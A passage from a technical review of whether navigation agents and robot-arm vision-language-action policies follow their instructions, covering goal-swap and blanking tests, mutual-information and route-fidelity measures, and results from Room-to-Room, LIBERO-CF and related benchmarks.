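Failures after a switch are harder to interpret than failures at the start, because the arm may be in a position from which the robot never learned the new task. ReSteer counts a state as steerable towards a task if the policy completes the task from there under the new instruction, so the score falls whether the policy can't do the task or ignores the instruction. Showing that the task was still possible requires separate evidence. Li and colleagues provided some by using a script to return the arm to its initial pose, then letting the unchanged policy continue under the new instruction. With π0.5, this succeeded in 90.0% of the switches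 made in committed states, so those states had rarely made the new task impossible.

### Goals kept out of training

An agent could pass every swap by storing one behaviour for each familiar instruction. Held-out goals test for more than stored behaviours, but an agent may fail on them because it lacks the competence to reach them, even if it follows its goal input. If the object, the words and the movement are all new, any of them could cause the failure.

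Tien-Smith and colleagues deal with this by withholding only combinations from the training instructions. Some instructions mention upside-down objects, including a striped cup. The training data also show the robot moving an upside-down white cup, but the instruction says only to move a white cup. No training instruction mentions an upside-down white cup. At test time, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand side by side, and the robot has to pick the upside-down one. As a control, they repeat some scenes with a direct instruction that calls for the same movement but needs no spatial inference. The robots succeeded in 81.7% to 89.2% of these controls, so difficulty with the movement cannot explain most failures with the original wording.

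Success with a held-out goal can also mislead. If the scene contains only one sensible object to pick up, the robot can succeed without understanding a new name for it. The robot may also respond to only part of a description. Zhao and colleagues examined 18 trials in which π0.5 missed its target and found that in 15 of them it had lifted an object that closely resembled the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a yellow lemon. If the lemon had been the only yellow object on the table, matching the colour would have looked like understanding the instruction.

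### Intervening inside the network

The most invasive tests change what parts of the network receive. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* gives one instruction to the part that produces actions and a different one, or none, to the part that processes images. If behaviour changes, the goal can act through that route, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe. But like blanking, giving the network two conflicting instructions creates a condition that never arises in normal use. These tests are best for explaining the result of a swap and cannot replace one.

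### Mutual information as a measurement

Full trials are slow, so Chen and colleagues also estimate how much the instruction affects a policy's next actions without carrying them out. At a given state s they compute, with L for the instruction,

I(A;L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

This is the conditional mutual information from the account of training, but measured on the policy instead of the data. The experimenter supplies every instruction in every state, so the value depends on how the policy responds, not on how well the scene predicts the instruction. With two equally frequent instructions, it ranges from 0 bits when both produce the same actions to 1 bit when the actions never overlap.

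For the estimate, Chen and colleagues draw 32 short action sequences from the policy under each instruction. Because actions are continuous, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every sample and adds the curves up to give a smooth estimate of how likely each action is. From this they calculate the entropy under each instruction and the entropy of all the samples pooled, then subtract the average per-instruction entropy from the pooled entropy. If the instruction makes no difference, pooling does not spread the samples out and the result is near zero. Density estimates become unreliable in many dimensions, so they describe each sequence only by its final action relative to the robot's current state.

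Low mutual information between instruction and action can show that a policy doesn't obey in a given state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two instructions in the probability of any set of actions. If it is ε and the instructions are equally likely, the mutual information is at least ε²/2 nats. So if obedience in some state required half the probability to move to other actions (ε = 0.5), the mutual information there would have to be at least 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, and a policy with a lower value can't be obeying there. Across several models and training methods, the estimated mutual information had a correlation of 0.74 with the score from full trials, and among variants of π0.5 the correlation exceeded 0.9.

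A high value is much less informative. The crossed-wire robot, which always brings the object it wasn't asked for, has the full 1 bit of mutual information. Chen and colleagues found that different instructions can push a policy towards different wrong actions, which raises the mutual information without completing any task. An instruction can also make the policy consistently choose one wrong action. They conclude that a high value is necessary for following instructions but not sufficient.

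To measure obedience, one has to say which change would be right. Li and colleagues do this when they calculate the share of the necessary change of direction, which they call the transmission ratio:

ρ = ⟨Δ, d*⟩ / ‖d*‖²

Here Δ is the change in the policy's average action when the instruction changes, and d* is the change that the new task requires, estimated from successful runs. If the arm should shift its motion 10 cm to the left, a 5 cm shift to the left gives 0.5, a 5 cm shift to the right gives −0.5, and a shift straight up gives 0. Mutual information could be equally high in all three cases.

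### Scenes in which the text is indispensable

All these tests are easier to interpret if the scene does not reveal the task. Zhao and colleagues built InstructMove around this requirement. Each episode has at least two goals that look plausible and are physically feasible, and exactly one of them matches the instruction. The robot therefore cannot tell from an image of the scene which goal to choose.

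The benchmark has four families of tasks, and in each the distractors differ from the target in whatever the instruction mentions. When the instruction names a category, the target lies among five objects of other categories. When it names an attribute such as colour or size, the target has two distractors of the same category. When it names a spatial relation, two objects of the same kind stand near a reference object, but only one is in the stated position, such as to the left. In the last family, the robot must choose both an object and a place to put it. To check that the robot could pick up the distractors too, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 trial grasps on every object in simulation and reviewed or removed those that the gripper often failed to hold.

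In picking tasks, half of the score is for reaching the right object and half is for lifting it, and the two are better considered separately. In the category task, the VLA GR00T N1.7 reached the right object in 76% of trials but lifted it in only 17%, so its main weakness was its grip rather than its choice of target.

Even when the instruction is needed to identify the goal, a policy that ignores language will still guess right some of the time. In the spatial task, picking one of the two matching objects at random would be right half the time. The four policies reached the correct object in 36% to 51% of trials, so none clearly did better than chance.

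The design covers only picking and placing. The policies also train on demonstrations from the same task families, so a good score may partly reflect practice with the format. A policy needs the text only until the arm commits to an object. Zhao and colleagues say they have not established whether simulator scores predict performance on real robots.

A goal-free baseline can check whether a benchmark works as intended. IQUAD, one of the datasets that Thomason and colleagues examined, uses randomly generated rooms so that the same question has different answers in different rooms. In unfamiliar rooms, a model that saw the room but not the question scored 43.5%, barely above the 41.7% from always giving the most common answer. The full model scored 88.3%.

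## Do navigation agents follow the directions they are given?

Some of the earliest evidence that agents neglect instructions comes from simulated agents that navigate buildings. The instructions did matter, but agents could often reach the right place without them. One would expect instructions to matter more in navigation than in tabletop tasks, because a hallway with four doors suggests a destination less clearly than a table with one bowl suggests a task.

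### The Room-to-Room task

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard benchmark, Room-to-Room. It uses panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken about 2.25 metres apart. The agent moves over a graph of these camera positions, with only a few ways to go from each. At each step it sees the view from its current position and can turn, move to a neighbouring position or stop.

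Anderson and colleagues created each route by choosing a start and an end point, usually in different rooms, and computing the shortest path between them. They kept paths of at least 5 metres with four to six moves. Paid workers then viewed each path and wrote directions for it, along the lines of "leave the bedroom, go down the hall and stop at the second door". The 21,567 instructions average 29 words.

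An agent succeeds if it stops less than 3 metres from the end point. In buildings outside the training data, people succeeded in 86.4% of trials and the best of the trained agents in 20.4%. A program that turned in a random direction and took five steps forward succeeded in 13.2%, partly because the routes are all of similar length.

The trained agents learned by imitation to predict the next action on the shortest path from their current position to the end point. Some were trained with teacher forcing, in which the agent takes the correct action whatever it predicted, so it never sees anything off the route. Others were trained with student forcing, in which the agent takes an action sampled from its own predictions, so it can stray from the route and see more of each house. Student forcing should also reduce the redundancy that builds up along a recorded route, because the agent can no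 longer reliably infer from its position where it should be heading.

### Agents without instructions and agents without sight

Thomason and colleagues applied their goal-free baseline to this task. They retrained Anderson and colleagues' agent with zeros in place of the instruction, the images or both. In the table, "familiar" houses are ones the agent saw in training, but with different instructions.

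| Success rate | Student forcing, familiar | Student forcing, new | Teacher forcing, familiar | Teacher forcing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 38.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| No instruction | 30.6% | 13.3% | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| No images | 15.4% | 13.9% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Neither | 4.1% | 3.2% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| Random walk | 15.9% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

With student forcing, the agent without an instruction scored about four-fifths as high as the full agent in familiar houses, possibly because it had learned where routes in those houses tend to end. In new houses, it did worse than the random walk. The instruction added about 8 percentage points in both familiar and new houses, so the full agent's high score in familiar houses mostly reflects something other than reading directions.

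With teacher forcing, the agent without images beat the full agent in new houses, by 22.1% to 19.6%. Even the agent with neither images nor directions slightly outperformed the random walk. It still received its own previous action and a list of the available actions. Thomason and colleagues point out that the recorded actions follow simple patterns, such as a left turn rarely coming straight after a right turn.

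Two other tasks show that how much an agent benefits from language depends on the design of the benchmark. In one, the agent had to walk to an object mentioned in a question. When starting 30 actions away, the full agent finished an average of 4.17 metres from the object, and the agent without the question finished 4.11 metres away. Thomason and colleagues take this as a sign that the full agent was not benefiting from language. In the other task, the agent had to go to a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave, depending on the question. The full agent succeeded in 77.7% of trials in familiar rooms, compared with 35.6% for the agent without the question.

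Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) found in *Are You Looking?* that stronger agents also gained little from image features in new houses. They trained two leading models of the time, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with and without these features. With student forcing, adding image features raised Speaker-Follower's success rate in familiar houses from 29.7% to 53.3%, but lowered it in new houses from 31.7% to 29.0%. Self-Monitoring's success rate rose from 36.1% to 62.8% in familiar houses, but only from 39.7% to 40.5% in new ones.

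An agent without sight can do this because it still knows which moves are possible. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent told to turn left at the couch doesn't need to see the couch if the graph allows a left turn in only one place. The training photographs came from only 61 buildings, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to recognize particular staircases and tables rather than staircases and tables in general.

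An agent can neglect either its images or its goal, and these are different faults. The agents without sight used their instructions, but only the parts they could match to the layout. The images did contain useful information. Hu and colleagues built an agent with three decoders (the parts that choose actions), one using image features, one using a list of detected objects and one using neither. Averaging the decoders' outputs gave 51.9% success in new houses, compared with 39.5% for a single decoder with all the same information.

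### Arriving without following the route

A person who writes "go through the kitchen to the bedroom" may care whether the agent goes through the kitchen, but Room-to-Room's success measure depends only on where the agent ends up. Anderson and colleagues chose this measure because they had told the people writing the directions that the robot need not follow the exact path, and they note that many of the instructions don't specify one. Under this measure, the directions serve only to identify the end point.

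Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stay on the Path* that agents should be judged on their route as well as their end point. A robot that leaves the described route may enter somewhere unwanted or dangerous, such as an unstable part of a collapsed building. They object that every correct route in Room-to-Room is also the shortest one, so an agent that reaches the end point efficiently will appear to have followed the directions even if it ignored them.

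The usual measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length (SPL), makes this worse. It is zero if the agent fails. Otherwise it is the shortest distance from start to end divided by the length of the agent's path. Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS), which compares the agent's path P with the described route R:

- PC = the average, over the points r on R, of exp(−d(r, P) / d_th)
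- EPL = PC × length of R
- LS = EPL / (EPL + |EPL − length of P|)
- CLS = PC × LS

Here d(r, P) is the distance from r to the nearest point of the agent's path, and d_th is the success threshold, which is 3 metres in Room-to-Room. PC measures how much of the route the agent covered. EPL is the expected path length for that coverage, and LS penalises paths that are longer or shorter than EPL.

Suppose the described route makes a 20-metre loop through five points, 5 metres apart, and an 8-metre corridor joins the first point to the last. An agent that takes the corridor reaches both ends but misses the middle three points by 5, 10 and 5 metres. Its PC is (1 + 0.19 + 0.04 + 0.19 + 1) / 5 ≈ 0.48, its EPL is about 9.7 metres and its LS is about 0.85, so its CLS is about 0.41. An agent that walks the whole loop has a CLS of 1. SPL reverses the ranking, giving 1 to the agent that took the corridor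 and 8/20 = 0.4 to the one that followed the directions.

To get routes that show this difference, Jain and colleagues joined pairs of Room-to-Room routes and their instructions into a dataset called Room-for-Room. In new houses, its routes average 20.2 metres, while the shortest path from start to end averages 10.1 metres. They trained two agents by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one agent for approaching and reaching the end point, and the other for reaching the end point and for a high CLS. They then tested each agent in new houses with the full instruction, only its last five tokens (words or punctuation marks), or no instruction.

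| Text at test time | End-point reward: success | End-point reward: CLS | Route reward: success | Route reward: CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 28.6% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Last five tokens | 23.4% | 20.4% | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| None | 19.0% | 17.4% | 15.5% | 23.0% |

Removing the directions lowered both agents' success rates by about ten points, so success rate alone would not have shown a difference between them. CLS fell by 3 points for the agent with the end-point reward and by almost 12 for the agent with the route reward. The first agent's path therefore depended very little on the directions, and rewarding the second agent for following the route made its path depend on them more.

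An agent can also have a low CLS because it wandered, not because it took a shortcut. The agent with the end-point reward walked 32.5 metres on average, much further than the described routes, so wandering must account for some of its low score. A random walk had a CLS of 22.3%, higher than this agent's with the full instruction, so CLS should be compared with a baseline, just as the success rate should.

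Jain and colleagues also gave the agents arbitrary instructions from elsewhere in the validation data, to check that the agents were not just reacting to an unfamiliar empty input. The results were similar to those with no instruction. This was not quite a swap test, because the researchers still scored each agent against the original route. The result shows that the agents abandoned that route, but not whether they tried to follow the new directions.

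CLS also doesn't depend on the order in which an agent visits the points on a route. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) uses it alongside normalised dynamic time warping, which does. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) introduced a dataset of better routes, which are longer and vary much more in length, so an agent gains less from walking a typical distance and stopping.

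### Which parts of the directions agents use

To find out which words in an instruction affect an agent, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, masked words in the instructions given to nine trained agents. They masked either the nouns, which they treated as object words, or a short list of direction words such as "left", "forward" and "stop". Because masking also leaves less text to read, they compared each result with the effect of masking the same number of randomly chosen words. Six agents navigated indoors, on Room-to-Room or Room-Across-Room, and three worked on Touchdown, a dataset of Manhattan street photographs. The table gives the relative fall in success.

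| Masked words | Room-to-Room | Room-Across-Room | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object words | 20–38% | 32–48% | 6–36% |
| As many random words | 8–31% | 23–35% | 15–55% |
| Direction words | 11–23% | 28–39% | 45–90% |
| As many random words | 3–12% | 9–14% | 8–23% |

The indoor agents used both object words and direction words, since masking either kind did more damage than masking random words. The outdoor agents relied heavily on direction words. Masking object words harmed them less than masking random words, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that these agents understood objects poorly. The comparison somewhat understates how much the agents used object words, because the random words could include direction words. Masking object words still cut the success rates of two of the three outdoor agents by about a third, though these two had completed only 12% and 15% of routes before masking.

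An agent can make use of the word "couch" in an instruction without finding the couch. Zhu and colleagues also kept the instructions intact but masked the mentioned objects in the photographs. On Room-to-Room, this cut success by only 5–24%, hardly more than masking other objects did (3–19%). The nouns may have helped partly by indicating what sort of route to expect. That would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that agents could do well without seeing anything.

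Schumann and Riezler (2022), in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, studied what outdoor agents use instead of the images. They trained agents in one part of Manhattan and tested them in another. Most of the agents' success in the new area depended on two simple inputs: the number of streets leaving the current point and the change in the agent's heading since the last step. On the map2seq dataset, the agent completed 30.3% of routes in the new area with these inputs and 4.7% without them. On familiar streets it completed 46.7% with them and 45.1% without them, so how much the agent needed them elsewhere would have been almost impossible to see from the usual test.

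They also describe a failure that looks like disobedience, in which an agent follows its instruction correctly but goes the wrong way. The simulator only lets an agent face along a street, so it may rotate the agent automatically on arrival at a junction. An agent instructed to turn right at the next junction then turns right from its new heading, because it has no information about the rotation. The change-in-heading input supplies that information.

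Such causes are hard to separate over a whole route, because one wrong turn affects everything after it. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) avoid this in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* by testing a single decision. They guide an agent along part of a recorded route, add one more sentence to its instruction and measure how the probabilities of its next action change. They only use places where the agent can follow the new sentence but could also do something else. Everything before the decision stays the same, so this tests whether the instruction controls the agent's action, though only for the next step.

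Yang and colleagues tested HAMT, one of the indoor agents in Zhu and colleagues' study, on partial routes. Without an added sentence, HAMT stopped at the end of the partial route about 65% of the time. When they added a direction to go in, such as right and then forward, it stopped about 19% of the time, and its choices shifted towards that direction. HAMT still gave some probability to moving forward whichever direction they added. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training routes, in which about a third of all moves changed the heading by less than 15 degrees. When the added sentence sent the agent towards an object or a room, they found only a modest relationship between instruction and action. The instruction therefore had considerable influence on whether HAMT turned or stopped, but less on which landmark it approached.

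### Agents built on large models

None of these experiments tested an agent built on a large language model or a large vision-language model, so their results may not apply to such agents. A model trained on far more text and images might connect "couch" to a couch in a new house more reliably, but it might also have stronger priors about where people usually want to go. Neither the older studies nor a higher success rate would show which effect matters more.

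Research on newer agents often has a different aim. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of letting these models move in the Room-to-Room benchmark. Its measures include CLS and a strict score that counts an episode only if every action matches the expert's. Both require more than stopping near the end point. But the expert takes the shortest path, so even a perfect match could partly reflect a habit of taking direct routes.

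*VLN-NF* (2026), a preprint, tests agents with instructions based on a false premise. In one kind of reference route, the agent goes to the target room, then repeatedly moves to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most unseen objects. The benchmark keeps an example only if this search covers at least 85% of the objects in the room. This makes it possible to distinguish an agent that searched the room properly from one that stopped at the door, which a measure based only on final position could not do.

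Another 2026 preprint, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* by Chen, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to the question of control. Their method, CanTest, uses a language model to write and alter instructions, runs three recent navigation agents on them and attributes each failure to the agent's perception, memory, planning or decision component. It found 23% to 34% more failures than the best competing method. Replacing the faulty component's output with the expected one fixed 81% to 97% of the failures.

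None of the four categories covers an agent that ignores its instruction. CanTest measures a planning error by how far the agent's planned route departs from an expert's. An agent that ignored "bedroom" and planned a sensible route to the kitchen would therefore get the same diagnosis as one that tried to reach the bedroom but planned badly, and substituting the expert's route would fix both failures. A swap test could distinguish them by changing the instruction and checking whether the planned route changes too.

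## Do robot arms do the task they are told or the task the scene suggests?

Swapping the goal is simpler with a robot arm than with a navigation agent, because an experimenter can restore the same simulated table and only has to name a different object on it. LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), the benchmark that *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced in February 2026, does this in LIBERO's scenes, with feasible instructions that the robot rarely or never received there during fine-tuning. It has four suites:

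- CF-Spatial (15 tasks): the instruction names an object that was only background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks): the instruction names a different object from the one that went with the scene.
- CF-Long (10 tasks): the task has several stages and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks): the instruction names an object that was absent from the fine-tuning data ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution").

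The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touched the named object, even if it did nothing more with it. The success rate is the share in which the robot completed the task. The experimenters scored both rates twice, once for the instructed task and once for the scene's original task. Each model ran every task 50 times, for 2,500 trials in all. The table gives averages over the four suites.

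| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four are VLAs with fine-tuning on LIBERO. Under LIBERO's usual instructions, the first three complete between 94% and 97% of trials.

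*MESA* (2026), another preprint, defines a language-following rate that combines two of these columns:

L = S / (S + D)

S is the rate at which the robot completes the instructed task, D is the rate at which it completes some other feasible task instead, and L is S/(S + D). If D covers only the original task, L is about 0.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, 18% for π0.5 and 26% for X-VLA. L leaves out trials in which the robot completed nothing, so those failures don't count as disobedience, but L still depends on skill. Suppose a robot chose the named object half the time, then completed 95% of its attempts at the practised task and 20% of its attempts at the new one. Its L would be 17%, about the same as π0.5's. The grounding rates are a better measure of which task the robot was attempting, and π0.5 touched the original object about twice as often as the named one.

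The averages hide large differences between suites. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but only 6.0% of CF-Object trials. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the instructed tasks in CF-Long and at most 4.4% in any other suite.

### Missing skill or neglected instruction?

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 often completed the original task when they were instructed to do a different one, and lack of skill cannot explain this.

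To test how much the original object contributed to the failures, the experimenters removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Unless removing the object also made grasping easier, π0.5 was therefore capable of many of the tasks it failed when the familiar object was in view.

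This is better evidence of skill than of obedience. With the original object gone, a robot that ignored its instruction might reach for whatever else looked graspable, which would sometimes be the named object. Swapping instructions again in the cleared scene would show how often this happens. The remaining failures are harder to explain. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials even after the removal, so a tendency to reach for the original object can't be its only problem.

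π0.5's grasp locations suggest that the two objects compete. With the original instruction, the grasps in 50 trials clustered tightly around the original object. With a new instruction, they spread over both objects, and with no instruction, they were mostly around the original one again.

Another test is to keep the instruction fixed and change the image. In the preprint *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA on short movements in a single direction, such as up or down. With the usual image, the predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, this fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the image usually outweighed the instruction. This was a small test of one policy, and the swapped image conflicted with the robot's joint readings as well as with the instruction.

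### The same test on a real arm

The LIBERO-CF experiments also used a real Franka arm, controlled by a version of π0.5 that had been trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. The model was then fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and, for most scenes, one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks. The arm ran ten trials per instruction.

The same model followed instructions more often when they named a brand than when they gave a position, though ten trials per instruction is a small sample. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and the 20 demonstrations lifted the middle one. When told to pick up the left cup, the arm went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. When told to pick up the right cup, it did so in seven of ten. In the other three, it went for the right-hand cup and lifted it, so the grasp was not especially hard.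 In another scene, with three drinks of identical shape, the 20 demonstrations lifted the Coke. When the experimenters asked for Sprite or Fanta, the arm went for the named drink in 19 of 20 trials.

The robot also often ignored the number and order of steps in the instruction. After demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple. When told to start with the banana, it often started with the apple. Jiang and colleagues likewise swapped targets in six real scenes, and the two VLAs they tested there mostly kept to the original targets.

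In four of these tasks, the experimenters varied how many demonstrations of the alternatives the model received alongside the 20 of the main task. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. Uncertainty about the goal in such a scene rises from 0 bits to 0.53 and 0.82 bits across these conditions. The improvement is consistent with a policy relying more on its instruction when the scene leaves more doubt about the goal. But the extra demonstrations also taught the movements, and the success rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

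### Why π0 does so badly without an instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* also reports a blanking test on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. These are the success rates without an instruction:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

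All three models score low on the Goal suite, as did the goal-free baseline that Lian and colleagues trained. On the other three suites, that baseline succeeded in at least 86% of trials. OpenVLA-OFT does about as well on those suites, but π0 does far worse, even though the scenes are the same.

The most likely reason is that an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input for π0 but not for the baseline, so π0 can control the arm poorly even when the image contains all the information needed for the task. It is unclear why OpenVLA-OFT performs so much better with the same unfamiliar input.

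The swaps in LIBERO-CF give little support to another possible reason, that π0 relies on its instruction more and therefore obeys it more. Removing the instruction cut π0's success on LIBERO Object from 98.8% to 26.8%, so π0 is very sensitive to language there. Yet in CF-Object, which tests the same kind of task, it touched the named object in 6.0% of trials and the original one in 59.4%. Over all four suites, its grounding rate was close to π0.5's, although the two models' results with the instruction removed were very different.

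### When nobody has asked for anything

π0.5's 10.2% on Goal without an instruction could easily suggest a robot that mostly fails to do anything. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, an October preprint, ran six checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) in the Goal kitchen and checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5 did the task that belonged to the trial in 9.0% of episodes, but it did some task in 94.0%.

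Each figure below is the share of 200 episodes in which the robot completed a task nobody had requested. Every instruction was tested with the same starting states and random seeds.

| Checkpoint | Empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
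| GR00T N1.7, official | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

None of the six models ever held still, which Jang and colleagues define as touching nothing, completing nothing and moving less than 5 cm. Even SmolVLA, whose figures were very low, moved in every episode. When its instruction was empty, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. SmolVLA was also the weakest of the six under normal instructions, so poor skill may partly explain its low figures.

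The checkpoints defaulted to different tasks. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while the official GR00T most often put it on top of the cabinet. The kitchen and the starting states were the same, so the default must depend on the model and its training as well as on the scene.

Jang and colleagues blame the way developers collect demonstrations. Every recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete steps where the robot stands still. The data therefore contain no examples of waiting.

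Impossible instructions had much the same effect as empty ones. When given instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", the two GR00T checkpoints completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

Three attempts to make the robots wait had mixed results. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six checkpoints. A second method compared the first planned actions under the given instruction with those under an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five checkpoints, but with π0.5 it also blocked 22.0% of genuine instructions. The third method fine-tuned GR00T to stay still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. It then never completed a task on such inputs, though the arm often drifted. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, it still completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes, so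 it had apparently learned to recognize empty or meaningless instructions rather than to judge whether a task was possible.

### Scenes that serve many tasks

The two GR00T checkpoints never held still, whatever the instruction, but they followed feasible instructions very well. When Jang and colleagues swapped in the instruction for another task in the Goal kitchen, the checkpoints completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, about the same as with the original instruction. With an empty instruction, they completed those same tasks in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes, so the instruction determined which task they did in this kitchen.

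OpenVLA-OFT completed only 0.4% of the instructed tasks in LIBERO-CF, but Jang and colleagues cite a result from Xie and Alanwar in which it completed the swapped task in 97% of Goal episodes. The Goal test is much easier because the robot had practised all ten tasks in the same kitchen.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, a September preprint, built training data from scenes that each serve many tasks. Their "scene entropy" is H(G|S) for the initial scene. If each task has equally many demonstrations, it is

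H = Σ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scenes, which gives 3.782 bits. The four LIBERO suites have 0.880 bits, and nearly all of that comes from Goal, whose ten tasks out of 40 contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.83.

Policies trained on such data do depend on language. Guo and colleagues score intent separately from execution. Intent means whether the robot attempts the right object, place or action. π0.5's intent score averaged 55.7% over all their tests and fell to 12.3% with an empty instruction.

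But making language necessary in training did not guarantee that the robots would find the named object. In scenes with spatial instructions such as "to the left of", π0.5's intent score was 99.1% on the training arrangements but 45.5% after the experimenters swapped the objects' positions. π0's fell from 98.2% to 0.0%. π0 had probably tied each sentence to a fixed place, a shortcut based on the instruction rather than the scene. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's scores a little but left large gaps on new arrangements and new wordings. Guo and colleagues did not test more varied training layouts, so broader data may still help.

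### Does narrow fine-tuning exaggerate the problem?

An important objection to LIBERO-CF is that it tests models just after fine-tuning on a few dozen tasks, most of which have their own scene. A model might have followed instructions well after its broad pretraining and then become worse at it during fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own benchmark, since task-specific fine-tuning may degrade pretrained abilities.

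One of the real-arm scenes gives the objection some support. The fine-tuning data for that scene showed only a cup, but π0.5 still succeeded in 50% of trials with a Rubik's Cube and 60% with a toy basketball. In four of its five failures with the cube, it fell back on behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Pretraining had evidently given it the ability to do these tasks, but the fine-tuned behaviour interfered.

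*When Vision Overrides Language* argues that LIBERO-CF closely resembles practical use, because people who buy such a model will fine-tune it on a few tasks of their own and expect it to handle other requests in the same room. This is a good reason to take the results seriously, but the results apply only to fine-tuned policies.

A small number of tasks doesn't seem to be the main problem either. The GR00T checkpoints that followed swapped instructions in the Goal kitchen had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO tasks. The version of π0.5 that Zhao and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task family in scenes full of plausible targets, and it followed swapped instructions about as well as the original ones. In both cases, the scene did not reveal the task. The variety of objects may matter too. On a real two-armed robot, with at least five similar distractors in view,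 π0.5 reached the named object in 19 of 50 trials after fine-tuning on 200 real demonstrations of the five target objects. When the fine-tuning data also included 2,000 simulated demonstrations of more varied objects, it did so in 34 of 50.

Fewer tests cover broadly trained models without narrow fine-tuning. The most relevant is in *π0.7* (2026), an April preprint from Physical Intelligence, which also developed π0. Its training recordings show robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and moving food from a fridge to a microwave. The company then asked real robots to do the reverse, putting dishes in the bin and moving food from the microwave to the fridge. Its earlier general models, π0.5 and π0.6, struggled with both tasks. Broad training can therefore also produce this kind of neglect if every recording of a situation shows the same behaviour.

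The newer model, π0.7, did much better on both tasks, evidence that a robot can learn to act against a strong habit in its training data. The developer ran these tests itself. They do not show which change helped, because π0.7 differs from its predecessors in its data, its architecture and the extra information in its prompts. On the fridge task, π0.7 also depended on a second model that turned the instruction into pictures of the desired next state. The policy then followed the pictures, so much of the interpretation of the instruction happened in the second model.

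A policy in *In-N-On* (2025), a preprint, also did well with several targets in view. After training on recordings of both people and robots, it moved towards the named object in 29 of 30 trials with instructions from the robot recordings and in 30 of 30 with instructions found only in the human recordings. In a burger-assembly task, it did so in 10 of 12 trials with each kind of instruction. The score counts only the direction of movement, which shows whether the robot was going for the named object.

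## Does a new instruction redirect an agent that has already started?

The robots that followed swapped instructions well in the Goal kitchen received the new instruction before they started moving. Switching the instruction mid-task is a stricter test, because the robot's motion then reveals the old task and, by Proposition 1, training may not penalise a policy for ignoring the instruction. A household robot would also often face this situation, because people change their minds.

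### Two identical bowls

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on the pair of LIBERO tasks with two identical bowls, one on the stove and one on a cabinet. They started the robot on one task and switched to the other task's instruction at a chosen control step. The table shows in how many of 20 trials the robot completed the new task.

| Model and switch | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
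|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, stove bowl to cabinet bowl | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| π0, cabinet bowl to stove bowl | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
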